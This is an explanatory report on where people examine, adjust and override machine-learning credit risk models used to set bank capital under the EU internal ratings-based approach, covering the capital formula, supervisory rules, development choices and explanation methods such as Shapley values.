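# Human control points in machine-learning credit risk models under the internal ratings-based approach

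## How internal ratings set bank capital, and where people can intervene

A bank can use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, only with its supervisor's permission, to calculate how much capital it must hold against credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Capital is, roughly, the money that a bank's owners have put into the business or left there, and it absorbs losses before depositors bear any. Under the alternative, the standardised approach, regulators set a percentage for each class of loan. Under the IRB approach, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if that happened. It then enters those estimates in the regulators' formula.

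A large share of European bank capital depends on such estimates. The European Central Bank (ECB) (2025) reported that, as of June 2024, internal models produced about 60% of the credit risk-weighted exposure of the banks it supervises directly. Risk-weighted exposure is the sum of a bank's loans and other claims, each weighted by its riskiness. Credit risk made up about 83% of those banks' total risk-weighted exposure, so internal credit models determined roughly half of the total.

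Banks have a reason to prefer low risk estimates. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (Rutkowski and Tarca, 2016) points out that the internal ratings-based approach costs more to run than the standardised approach but usually leads to a lower capital requirement. The bank can use the capital it saves to lend more. European rules therefore place people at many stages of a model's life. A control point here is a defined stage at which a named person or unit can examine, change, block or reverse what a model does. Ex-ante controls apply before the bank puts a model into use, and ex-post controls apply to its outputs and performance afterwards. Machine learning makes both kinds of control harder because it can produce models that their own users find hard to understand.

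### Risk parameters, grades and the use test

A bank's capital requirement under this approach depends mainly on three estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after selling collateral and collecting what it can. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. On a loan of €1 million with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, the bank expects to lose €4,000 over the year.

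A bank usually ranks corporate borrowers by risk, divides the ranking into grades, and estimates one probability of default (PD) for each grade, rather than for each company, from default rates over many years. It sorts consumer loans into pools in a similar way. Practitioners call the ranking step "risk differentiation" and the estimation step "risk quantification". Banks have mostly looked to machine learning for the ranking step.

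The governing law in the EU is *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR). Article 142 defines a "rating system" to include the methods, processes, controls, data and IT behind a rating, so the people who check and adjust ratings are part of the system that the supervisor approves.

Under the use test in Article 144 of the CRR, the ratings and loss estimates a bank uses to calculate its capital requirement must also play an essential role in credit approval, risk management, internal capital allocation and corporate governance. In its current *Guide to internal models*, the ECB (2026) expects staff to assign or update a rating before anyone assesses a credit line, lending policies to refer to the ratings, and the people who monitor borrowers to learn promptly when a rating changes. A bank applying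 for the IRB approach for the first time must show that it has used broadly compliant rating systems in this way for at least three years. A bank may adjust the regulatory figures for business use, for instance by removing a conservative add-on, if it can justify and document the difference.

The ECB justifies the use test by arguing that lenders who work with a rating every day notice when it is wrong and can tell the modellers. But a loan officer who wants to close a deal also wants the customer to get a good rating, which lowers the bank's capital requirement. This is one reason the CRR requires the unit responsible for rating systems to be independent of the people who lend.

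### The capital formula, and one loan

Expected loss is an ordinary cost of lending, and banks cover it through pricing and provisions. Capital covers the unexpected losses of a very bad year. The formula converts a borrower's average PD into the PD the same borrower would have in such a year.

In Rutkowski and Tarca's account, a company defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold within the year. The change in the company's assets is √R × Y + √(1 − R) × Z, where Y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, Z represents the company's own fortunes, and R measures how strongly borrowers' assets move together. Y and Z are independent standard normal variables. The threshold is set so that the company falls below it with probability PD. If the economy is in state y, the company defaults when Z is less than (threshold − √R × y) / √(1 − R), and the normal distribution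 gives the probability of that. Regulators set y to a state of the economy so bad that a worse one would occur only one year in a thousand.

For a loan to a company that is not in default, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the international bank capital standards that contains the formula, leads to this calculation:

P = N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) )

K = LGD × (P − PD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

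Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the borrower's probability of default in the very bad year.
- N is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and G is its inverse, so G(0.999) is about 3.09.
- R is the asset correlation. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), with w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)). Smaller firms get a lower value and large financial institutions a higher one.
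- M is the effective maturity of the loan in years.
- b is the maturity adjustment, (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², where ln is the natural logarithm.
- K is the capital requirement per euro of exposure. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, the basic minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets.

Regulators fix everything here except PD, LGD, EAD and M. Subtracting PD from P removes the expected loss, which the rules treat separately.

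For example, a bank might lend €1 million to a large company, with an LGD of 40% and a maturity of 2.5 years, and then move the company from a grade with a PD of 1% to one with a PD of 2%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| PD in the very bad year, P | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | about 82% | about 102% |
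| Capital at 8% | about €66,000 | about €82,000 |

The probability of default (PD) doubles, but the capital rises by only about a quarter. This is because the correlation and the maturity factor both fall as PD rises. The correlation falls on the assumption that when weak firms fail, it is more often because of their own problems.

In the theory behind the formula, a person who changes one grade changes the bank's capital requirement. The theory assumes a portfolio with so many loans that no single one matters much. The borrowers' individual luck then averages out, and the loss in a given state of the economy is the sum of what each loan contributes. Each loan therefore has its own capital amount, whatever else the bank holds. Real portfolios are finite, but Rutkowski and Tarca judge those of large banks to be close enough. In practice, the output floor in the 2024 revision of the CRR can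 limit the effect of a grade change, because it stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling too far below the standardised figure. Where the floor binds, changing one rating may leave the bank's total requirement the same.

In the example, one decision about one borrower makes a difference of €16,000. An analyst who moves a grade boundary during development may shift a thousand such loans at once, making a difference of €16 million. Credit officers can intervene far more often than developers, but each intervention has a much smaller effect.

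### What counts as machine learning, and how far banks use it

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks across the EU, reserves the term "machine learning" for the more complex techniques. Its *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) defines these as models that have many parameters, need a large volume of data to estimate, and can reflect non-linear relations between variables. The ECB uses nearly the same description in its guide, adds that such techniques are highly complex and hard to explain, and expressly excludes linear and logistic regression.

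A logistic regression gives each risk driver a fixed weight, so an extra unit of debt always changes the log-odds of default by the same amount. A gradient-boosted model combines hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It can represent a pattern in which debt hardly matters for a firm with steady revenue but matters a great deal once revenue drops. No single coefficient records that pattern, so a reviewer has to reconstruct it from the model's behaviour.

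The ECB also scales its expectations to whether machine learning is a central or supporting component of the rating system. If a bank uses boosted trees only to shortlist variables and then fits an ordinary regression on those variables, its reviewers can still read the final model line by line, which they could not do if the trees ranked the borrowers directly.

The EBA's report describes how banks used machine learning in capital models in the early 2020s. It draws on 14 responses, eight of them from associations, to 17 questions in a November 2021 discussion paper. Most banks with internal models relied on variants of regression. Those that used machine learning, or intended to, did so mainly for PD and mainly to rank borrowers. One respondent explained that a bank can build a ranking on a fairly short run of data, while the PD of a grade has to rest on a long-run average, and new data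 sources do not go back far enough. Respondents also mentioned random forests (many decision trees whose results the modeller averages) and boosted trees for selecting risk drivers. Some built challenger models, which a bank runs beside its official model to see whether the official one misses anything. A few used machine learning to value real estate collateral, and supervisors in several countries suspected that this was more common than the responses indicated. The EBA advised caution about the conclusions because it had few responses and they mixed plans with practice.

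Banks do not need IRB permission to adopt a credit scoring model, which helps them decide whether to lend and on what terms. The EBA found that, within credit risk, EU banks used machine learning mainly for scoring and less for capital, partly because they doubted it could meet the IRB rules. More recent supervisory data also cover scoring, but not the models that set capital. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in AI use between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring and fraud detection, based on returns from 107 large banks in the first year and 110 in the second. Supervisors then held workshops with 13 banks that had reported such uses. These banks mostly scored borrowers with models built from decision trees, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. About half had set up policies or committees specifically for AI.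 Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample, and it cannot show how common AI use is because the supervisors chose only banks that already used it.

Under the use test, a bank that uses a machine-learning rating to calculate capital must also use it in lending, or document good reasons for leaving part of it out. The ECB also sees a risk that a bank could introduce bias by retraining the lending version more often than the capital version, or by adding variables from unconventional sources such as online behaviour. The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide in July 2025 because the industry had asked for clarification. This suggests that banks with internal models are interested in machine learning, but it does not show how widely they use it.

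### The people along a model's life

In its guide, the ECB divides the life of a model into development, calibration, validation, supervisory approval where necessary, implementation, application and review of estimates. Different people can intervene at each step.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development and calibration | Developers, with advice from business experts | Choose data, risk drivers and model settings; define grades and estimate their PDs |
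| Validation before use | Validation function | Challenge the design, test the model on data it has not met, report deficiencies |
| Internal approval | Senior management and management body | Approve the model, refuse it or send it back |
| Supervisory approval | ECB or national supervisor | Grant or refuse permission, or attach conditions |
| Implementation | Credit risk control unit and IT staff | Check that the live system reproduces the approved model |
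| Application | Credit officers | Check inputs, supply qualitative assessments, override a rating in defined cases |
| Monitoring and yearly review | Credit risk control unit and validation function | Detect deterioration and call for recalibration or a new model |
| Any stage | Internal audit | Examine whether the other controls work |

The credit risk control unit (CRCU) is responsible for the design, performance and upkeep of the bank's rating systems. It reports directly to senior management and must be independent of the staff who originate or renew loans. It may divide its tasks among several teams, and in many banks it includes the model developers. The validation function must be separate from the developers, since the CRCU would otherwise judge its own work. Validators examine every model before its first use and once a year after that.

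Both senior management and the management body must approve the material aspects of all rating and estimation processes. The law requires senior managers to have a good understanding of the rating systems and members of the management body to have a general one. In practice, their understanding can be limited. The ECB looks for evidence of it, and considers it best practice for minutes to show that the management body or its committee debated and challenged a model. Boosted trees are harder to understand and challenge than a ten-line scorecard. The EBA recommends that developers give managers a high-level document naming the model's key drivers.

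Validators can delay a model, although they do not approve it for use. If the bank's own control functions have found that the rating system materially departs from the regulation, the ECB does not consider the application ready and expects the bank to fix the defects before applying. The supervisor's permission is the only control in the table that lies outside the bank. Supervisory control continues after the first approval, because the ECB investigates and monitors models in use, and material changes need separate permission.

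The credit officer comes last and is the only person in the sequence who routinely looks at one borrower at a time. An officer who visits a company may know that its founder is ill or that a large order has been cancelled. In some cases the officer may override the rating by replacing an input or the result and documenting the decision. The ECB expects officers to know the strengths and limits of the rating system, and developers to take officers' feedback into account. Officers who cannot tell why the model gave a company its grade can still report that the grade looks wrong, but developers learn little from such a report.

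Banks commonly describe this division of labour as three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that take the risk, here the lenders. The second line sets limits and checks on them, and the ECB places compliance and the credit risk control unit (CRCU) there. The third line is internal audit, which reports directly to the management body and reviews everyone else's work, including the validators'. The scheme fits credit models a little awkwardly because the CRCU is a second-line unit for loans but also produces the models, so much of the real checking of a model happens between two groups in the risk department. It is uncertain how well the second and third lines can oversee newer techniques. The 13 banks in the ECB workshops were still working to make both lines' oversight of AI adequate, and Singh and colleagues single this out as an area that may need further development.

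### The duty to add human judgement

Article 174 of the CRR is the legal basis for much of the human role. It applies whenever a bank uses statistical models or other mechanical methods to assign borrowers to grades or pools, so it covers boosted trees as well as regression. Under points (a) to (d), the model must predict well and have no material biases, the data must represent the bank's actual borrowers, and the bank must vet the inputs and validate the model regularly.

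Point (e) requires the bank to "complement the statistical model by human judgement and human oversight", to review the grades that the model assigns and to make sure that staff use models appropriately. The reviews must aim to find and limit errors that stem from the model's weaknesses. Those who exercise judgement must take into account all relevant information that the model leaves out. The bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results.

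The text does not specify how much judgement is enough, or whether someone has to look at every rating. Guidance from the EBA and the ECB partly answers these questions. The EBA's guidelines on risk estimates, in a passage reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017), apply the duty to model building. Experts should assess the model's assumptions and whether each risk driver works in line with its economic meaning, and the bank should analyse how their judgement affects the model's performance. For rating individual borrowers, the ECB's guidance is that a bank should rely more on the statistical model as the number of relevant observations increases.

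Machine learning needs a lot of data, so it suits a bank with a million credit card customers far better than one with three hundred large corporate borrowers and a handful of past defaults. The corporate lender has little to train a model on, so its analysts' opinions count for a lot. In the credit card portfolio, an officer's opinion of any one customer should count for little, so most of the human contribution under Article 174(e) has to come from the people who design, test and monitor the model.

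Where officers judge individual cases, they must consider what the model leaves out, and this becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an officer learns that a company has lost its biggest customer. If the model uses ten accounting ratios from last year's balance sheet, the rating plainly does not reflect the loss, and the officer can adjust for it. If the model uses several hundred inputs, including payments through the company's account, falling receipts may already have lowered the rating, and a further downgrade would count the loss twice. The EBA therefore recommends that overrides rest only on matters the automatic rating does not sufficiently reflect, and it acknowledges that complex techniques could make it harder to add the human judgement the CRR requires. Some banks confirmed this in the consultation. One association called expertise in the techniques the greatest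 challenge in developing machine-learning models for the IRB approach.

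## Human judgement while the model is built

Judgement in development covers the expert decisions that shape a model before it rates anyone, such as which data to train it on and which inputs to allow. Judgement in application concerns one borrower's rating once the model is in use. The two require different knowledge, as the EBA (2021) explained in its discussion paper on machine learning. A developer judges whether a risk driver makes economic sense across the whole portfolio, while a credit officer works out what the model has missed about one company. The bank can also test a developer's decision on past data before it affects any borrower.

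According to the bank's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo received supervisory approval in 2021 for machine-learning components of a capital model that rates small businesses. The bank built them with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. It chose to apply machine learning to portfolios where staff seldom override ratings.

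### Labels, samples and risk drivers

The developer first needs to know which past borrowers defaulted. A borrower more than 90 days late on a material sum is automatically in default, but the bank must also use its judgement and record a default when it considers a borrower unlikely to pay in full. If one regional office flags struggling firms earlier than another, the data will show more defaults in its region even if its firms are no weaker. In a regression, that difference can affect the model only through the terms the analyst included. In boosted trees, it can enter through combinations of inputs that happen to identify the region, such as industry and firm size, and there is no coefficient in which to see it. For all internal models that use labels based on judgement, the ECB expects clear guidelines and regular checks that different people do not label cases in systematically different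 ways.

Developers then decide how many years of data to use, which borrowers to exclude and how to divide the rest. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, submitted by one respondent to the EBA's consultation, counts the length of the data and the way of dividing them among the human choices, along with the cost function, which defines the error that training minimises. A regression usually needs only two samples, one to fit the model and one to check it, but boosted trees often need three. The EBA explains that the training sample determines the model's parameters, the validation sample determines its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), and the test sample measures performance. The developers use the validation sample, which is unrelated to the validation function. In a portfolio with 300 defaults, a 60/20/20 split leaves only 60 defaults for the final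 test.

The developer also has to decide whether past data are a fair guide to the future. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, written on behalf of several institutions, points out that models built on data from before 2020 contain no pandemic risk factors, and that experts can identify such factors faster than a complex model can.

Developers usually cut a long list of candidate risk drivers to a short list. Intesa Sanpaolo drew up its long list as it would for a traditional model and trained XGBoost on it. It then measured how much each driver contributed to the predictions and kept only the most important drivers, provided that performance hardly changed. An algorithm can do most of this work. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for large banks, welcomed this automation in its *Response to Discussion Paper Machine Learning for IRB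 Models* (2022) as a way to remove subjectivity from the selection. In the same answer, AFME also listed cases in which staff use their knowledge of the business to challenge the selected variables.

The second practice is worth keeping. Developers might find, for example, that customers who log in at night default more often. When a non-financial variable like this is statistically significant, the EBA expects the bank to investigate how it translates into financial terms, and suggests checking whether a financial variable would separate good borrowers from bad ones equally well. The ECB adds that a bank using many drivers has more to justify, and that developers should consult business experts about the rationale for each driver.

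A driver can also cause harm outside the model it improves. A firm that builds models for banks warned in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* against using the same account transactions to estimate both PD and LGD. The two estimates could then move together, and the capital formula accounts for such a link only through the requirement that LGD reflect an economic downturn. The bank could hold too little capital, and tests of the PD model alone would not reveal the shortfall. The firm also advised leaving out factors measured over very short periods. This may reduce predictive power somewhat, but it makes ratings steadier over the economic cycle.

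### Model class and hyperparameters

Whether boosted trees predict better than a regression depends on the portfolio. Intesa Sanpaolo tested XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression, and preferred XGBoost for its accuracy and stability. The respondent answering for several institutions described the gains as limited, because many portfolios are homogeneous and regression already predicts defaults in them very well. The French Banking Federation reported in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning for capital models. One member was considering a random forest to estimate how likely a defaulted borrower was to recover, because logistic regression and a single decision tree had performed poorly.

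After choosing the model class, the developer sets the hyperparameters. For a decision tree, the main one is depth, the maximum number of successive tests it can apply to a borrower's data. According to the EBA's discussion paper, a tree of depth two can use at most three variables and produce four different predictions, while a tree of depth ten can use up to 1,023 variables and produce 1,024. A boosted model adds up the predictions of many trees, so the developer must also choose the number of trees and the weight of each new one.

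Developers who choose the settings (hyperparameters) that give the smallest error on the training data will nearly always get a model that is too complex. Such a model overfits, meaning that it reproduces chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur among new borrowers. Intesa Sanpaolo's developers therefore used a grid search with cross-validation. They tried many combinations of settings, and for each one they divided the data into, say, five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The ECB expects banks to identify all relevant hyperparameters and, unless they can justify another method, to set them according to how well the model performs on data it was not trained on.

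People still choose the range of settings to search and the measure of error, and they decide between settings that perform equally well. AFME's members observed that many different starting settings give similar results and that no consistent method finds a single best one. If there are twenty combinations whose scores differ by less than the margin of error, a developer can choose the one with the shallowest trees and lose almost no performance.

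### Constraints in place of coefficients

In a logistic regression, the analyst checks the sign and size of each coefficient. If the coefficient on debt is negative, more debt lowers the estimated PD, and the analyst looks for the cause. Often the model contains two overlapping measures of debt, and removing one solves the problem. A boosted model has no such coefficients, so the analyst instead chooses the list of drivers, sets constraints for training, and afterwards tests the fitted relation between the drivers and PD.

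In one common test, the analyst takes a sample of real borrowers, sets everyone's debt to the same value, leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many values of debt gives a curve. The EBA recommends a statistical analysis of this sort for each driver, followed by an assessment of whether the relation makes economic sense. Because the curve is an average, it can rise smoothly even when the estimated PD falls with debt for one group of firms, such as young companies.

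A monotonic constraint on debt prevents the model's predicted risk from falling when debt rises and the other inputs stay the same. If f is the model's estimate, d is debt and x is all the other inputs, the constraint requires f(d₂, x) ≥ f(d₁, x) whenever d₂ > d₁, for every x. XGBoost rejects any split on debt that would give the more indebted side a lower predicted risk. It also limits later splits within each branch so that they cannot reverse this order. Since each tree's output then rises or stays level as debt rises, so does the sum of the trees.

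To set a monotonicity constraint, the analyst must know in advance whether an increase in a driver raises or lowers risk, but some drivers can do either. Firms whose sales are collapsing are risky, but so are many firms whose sales double in a year. The constraint also fixes only the direction of an effect, so a developer still has to check its size.

### When estimated risk falls as debt rises

Suppose a bank trains boosted trees on small firms without constraining how debt affects the estimated probability of default (PD). The estimated PD falls from 3% for firms with no debt to 1.5% for firms whose debt equals a fifth of their assets, then rises steadily as debt increases. Article 179(1)(a) of the CRR requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive and to be based on the material drivers of risk. The bank's lending staff say debt makes a firm more fragile, so the initial fall looks wrong.

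The data may be wrong. For example, the accounting system may have entered zero for firms that had not filed accounts, and such firms often fail. The bank's lending policy can also make the data misleading. If the bank lent to indebted firms only when an officer knew something good about them, the indebted firms in its records are unusually sound.

The effect may also be real. Some firms have no debt because no one will lend to them, while a modest loan from another bank indicates that the other bank found the firm creditworthy.

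The model may instead have overfitted. Suppose 400 firms lie in the dip and six of them defaulted. If the true PD were 3%, the expected number of defaults would be twelve, and six or fewer would occur by chance about 4% of the time. An analyst who examines one such range for each of fifty drivers should therefore expect to find about two dips of this size by chance.

| Explanation | What the analyst would find | What the analyst may do |
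|---|---|---|
| Data artefact | The dip disappears when firms with missing accounts form a separate group, or when the analyst allows for past lending policy | Correct the records or mark missing values separately, then retrain; reconsider the sample |
| Overfitting | The dip moves or disappears when the model is retrained on other parts of the data | Use shallower trees, require more firms in each final group, or impose the constraint |
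| Real effect | The dip appears in every part of the data and in several different years, and lenders can account for it | Keep it and document the reason, or add a driver that captures the cause and then constrain debt |

If the effect is real, imposing the constraint would make the model worse. The model could not rate the debt-free firms as riskier, so it would give both groups roughly the same PD, about 2.25% if they are equally large. That is too low for the debt-free firms and too high for the other group, and Article 174 rules out material biases. But leaving an unexplained dip in place is hard to reconcile with Article 179. If the tests do not show whether the effect is real, the constraint is easier to defend, because the bank has neither an explanation for the pattern nor enough data to rely on it.

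Experts can think of a reason for almost any curve once they have seen it. Developers can guard against this by recording the expected direction of each driver before training. The respondent for several institutions also cautioned against treating explainability as causality. A curve shows how the estimate changes with debt, but not why.

It is also unclear to whom an estimate must be intuitive. The same respondent expected acceptance problems where a model contains non-linear effects that credit officers do not know about. Such effects are a main reason for using machine learning. AFME asked whether a bank could use a complex model that it could explain in quantitative terms but not fully in business terms. The ECB's current guide partly answers this. Where the relation between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects banks to support plausibility with explainability techniques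 such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. It still expects an economic rationale for the model and its drivers, so a quantitative explanation alone is unlikely to be enough.

### Does expert pruning throw away signal?

Experts may make a model worse when they remove a driver or forbid a pattern that helped the algorithm predict default. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measures this effect for monotonic constraints by comparing boosted models of PD with and without them on five public datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Its main measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

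On the two large datasets, with about 150,000 and one million loans, the constraints typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.2%, and the loss was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all five datasets, the average loss was 0.6% for CatBoost and 0.9% for each of the other two. A 0.9% loss lowers an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.79. On one dataset, German Credit, the constraints improved CatBoost's results, perhaps by preventing some overfitting. The study suggests that the loss depends on how many drivers the developer constrains relative to the sample size.

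The objection therefore has little force against constraints in a large consumer portfolio. It carries more weight for small samples, where constraining every driver may noticeably reduce predictive power. The study also does not show what happens when experts remove drivers altogether. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes using explanations of a complex model to choose the drivers, then training a transparent model on only those drivers. The approach is meant to keep the complex model's predictive power, and the test data are loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. However, a complex model guides the choice of drivers in this approach, so its success would not justify removing variables by instinct.

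### From scores to grades

After the model scores the borrowers, an algorithm can propose the boundaries between grades. AFME's members reported that people then inspect the number of grades and check whether the default rates of neighbouring grades cross over time, which would mean the supposedly safer grade was sometimes riskier.

The number of grades affects capital even if the bank's average PD stays the same. Suppose two loans have the same terms as the €1 million loan in the earlier example. If both are in a grade with a PD of 1.5%, the risk weight is about 94%. If the bank can separate them into grades with PDs of 1% and 2%, the average risk weight is about 92%, and the two loans together need about €3,000 less capital. The curve relating capital to PD flattens as PD rises, so separating borrowers better tends to lower total capital. AFME cites a Bank of Spain study that put the potential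 saving from XGBoost at 12.4% to 17% of capital requirements under the IRB approach. The saving is legitimate if the borrowers' risks really differ, but it also gives developers a reason to believe in differences that may not last.

Machine learning makes it more likely that a model's grades will appear to separate risky borrowers from safe ones better than they do. Banks commonly use the same data to train the ranking and to estimate the PD of each grade. Boosted trees fit their training data more closely than they fit new borrowers, so in that sample too few defaulters land in the best grades and too many in the worst. The ECB warns that the resulting PDs could be too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky, and expects banks to assess and address this bias. One remedy is to score each borrower with a version of the model trained without that borrower, and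 to calculate the grades' default rates from those scores.

### Justifying complexity and repeating the result

The EBA recommends that banks avoid unnecessary complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. In particular, they should avoid:

- an excessive number of drivers, or drivers that add no significant information;
- unstructured data, such as text, if conventional data predict about as well;
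- complex modelling choices if simpler ones give similar results.

The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) objects that machine-learning algorithms and their data are not inherently more complex than traditional methods, and that complexity depends on the application. The ECB partly accommodates this objection by expecting banks to assess the complexity of every internal model regularly, based mainly on the mathematical method, the amount and types of data, and the role of machine learning within the model. A model that uses machine learning is more likely to count as material, and material models require closer validation and more reporting to management.

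Neither authority says how large an improvement justifies how much complexity. The model-building firm plots predictive power against the number of factors and how easy they are to interpret, and chooses the point where its experts think the balance is best. Suppose going from 15 factors to 60 raises the AUC from 0.800 to 0.803. The developers would have to justify 45 more relations for a gain that might disappear next year. The ECB also lets banks count benefits other than accuracy, such as more efficient decisions.

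Reviewers can test such claims only if they can rebuild the model. Training often involves chance, for instance when each tree uses a random part of the data. The ECB therefore expects developers to record all parameters and hyperparameters and to store the seeds, the numbers that start the random sequence. It also expects them to store the exact order of the observations for methods whose results depend on it, such as random forests and boosting. According to the model-building firm, seeds alone do not guarantee the same result when a bank spreads training across many processors. Security updates can also force the bank to replace the software libraries it used. If a rebuilt model then rates borrowers differently, reviewers cannot easily tell whether a developer's decision or the computing environment caused the difference.

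### Where banks let people intervene

The EBA asked banks in its discussion paper where they allow human intervention. Intesa Sanpaolo answered that people select the initial set of drivers and judge whether the final model is appropriate. The model-building firm said that experts exclude some factors in advance and prefer others in the short list or the final model. AFME's members also named the choice of algorithm, its parameters and its boundary conditions, but saw opportunities to automate the whole process. The respondent for several institutions said that developers and business staff at those banks decide together whether to use a machine-learning method instead of the classic one. The French federation called the question unclear and not specific to machine learning.

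The federation has a point, since people choose drivers and approve final models in regression too. But the answers focus on the drivers and the finished model. Intesa Sanpaolo, AFME and the model-building firm did not mention the default label in their answers, although an inconsistent label affects everything the model learns.

Intervening at any of these steps requires skills that many banks were short of at the time of the consultation. Respondents told the EBA that developers need to understand the theory, tune hyperparameters, test for overfitting and program with the standard libraries. They planned to hire specialists, train existing staff and move people between teams. The ECB expects every relevant legal entity in a banking group to have sufficient knowledge of machine learning, so a subsidiary cannot rely solely on experts at head office.

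The EBA concluded that banks generally did not outsource the development of machine-learning models, but the model-building firm, which sells such services, reported that many banks did so or planned to, with their own staff following the work. The ECB expects a bank that outsources to keep enough knowledge in-house to understand the model's main assumptions and judge when it needs changing. The bank's lending staff also need a say while the supplier is still choosing drivers and constraints, because changing either after the model is finished means training it again.

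## What explanation techniques show reviewers and users

Suppose a finished boosted-tree model gives a construction firm a probability of default (PD) of 12%. The cause could be the firm's debts, a wrong entry in its accounts, or a chance pattern in the training data, and each calls for a different response. A reviewer or credit officer who sees only the 12% cannot tell which response is needed. The Swiss supervisor FINMA has warned that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce (reported in Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*).

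### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its calculation. A short scorecard qualifies, and so does a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. For a model that nobody can follow, the bank can add a post hoc explanation, a separate calculation that describes how the finished model behaves.

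Interpretability is a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. By that measure, a person can follow a decision tree with four final groups but not one with a thousand, although both work the same way. An analyst may be able to understand any single tree in a boosted model but not the sum of 500.

A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all borrowers, and a local explanation covers one borrower's result. The two can differ sharply. If only one firm in 500 has recently faced a court claim from a creditor, that input will rank low in a global explanation but may account for most of that firm's rating. Validators mainly need global explanations, and credit officers mainly need local ones. Where a bank needs explanation tools, the ECB expects them to provide both.

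Shapley values are the most common tool. Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models* reports that 40% of respondents to the EBA's consultation use them, while 28% use fuller documentation, 20% graphical tools and 8% sensitivity analysis. The consultation drew few responses, so these shares are rough.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. In a credit model, the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the borrower's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. The value for input i is

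φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such S. In words, the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes when input i is added, and averages that change over all possible orders.

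Suppose the construction firm's PD is 2% at the baseline, 5% with its high leverage alone, 4% with its late payments alone, and 12% with both. With two inputs there are two orders:

| Order | Leverage adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage first | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 12 − 5 = 7 points |
| Late payments first | 12 − 4 = 8 points | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Average | 5.5 points | 4.5 points |

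The two averages sum to 10 percentage points, which is the full rise from 2% to 12%. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) calls this property local accuracy and lists two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent input is assigned a value of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input counts for more, the value assigned to that input does not fall. Only one way of dividing the prediction has all three properties, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

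A boosted model normally cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP, the standard software for this method, fills the gap with values from a background sample of other borrowers and averages the predictions. Because twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, SHAP either samples some of them or uses a shortcut designed for trees. In a typical result from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the average risk score was 0.3, one loan applicant's characteristics together raised it to 0.68, and a chart showed how much each one contributed.

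In a capital model, the explanation values usually describe the score that ranks the borrower. The PD used for capital comes from the borrower's grade, so a driver can change the score noticeably without changing the grade or the capital requirement.

### What the contributions leave out

If the firm had normal leverage, its PD would fall by 8 points, from 12% to 4%, though an officer might read the 5.5 points for leverage as the size of that fall. Normal payment behaviour instead would lower the PD by 7 points, to 5%. These falls add up to 15 points, more than the whole 10-point rise, because 5 of the 10 points arise only when both problems are present. The Shapley calculation splits those 5 points equally between leverage and payment behaviour, but the result does not show the split.

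A counterfactual explanation is more useful for showing what would lower the PD. It identifies the smallest change in the inputs that would change the result, such as the reduction in debt that would move the firm up one grade. Because it describes only the model, the change it identifies may not make the firm safer. For example, a construction firm that sells its cranes to repay a loan lowers its leverage but may then be unable to finish its contracts.

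The contributions also do not show whether 12% is right. They and the 2% baseline add up to 12% whether the firm's true PD is 3% or 20%. If a clerk typed an extra zero in the firm's debt, the software will attribute the high PD to leverage, correctly describing how the model reached the wrong rating. An officer who knows the firm may then catch the mistake, because the explanation draws attention to the debt figure.

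### Curves and sensitivity tests

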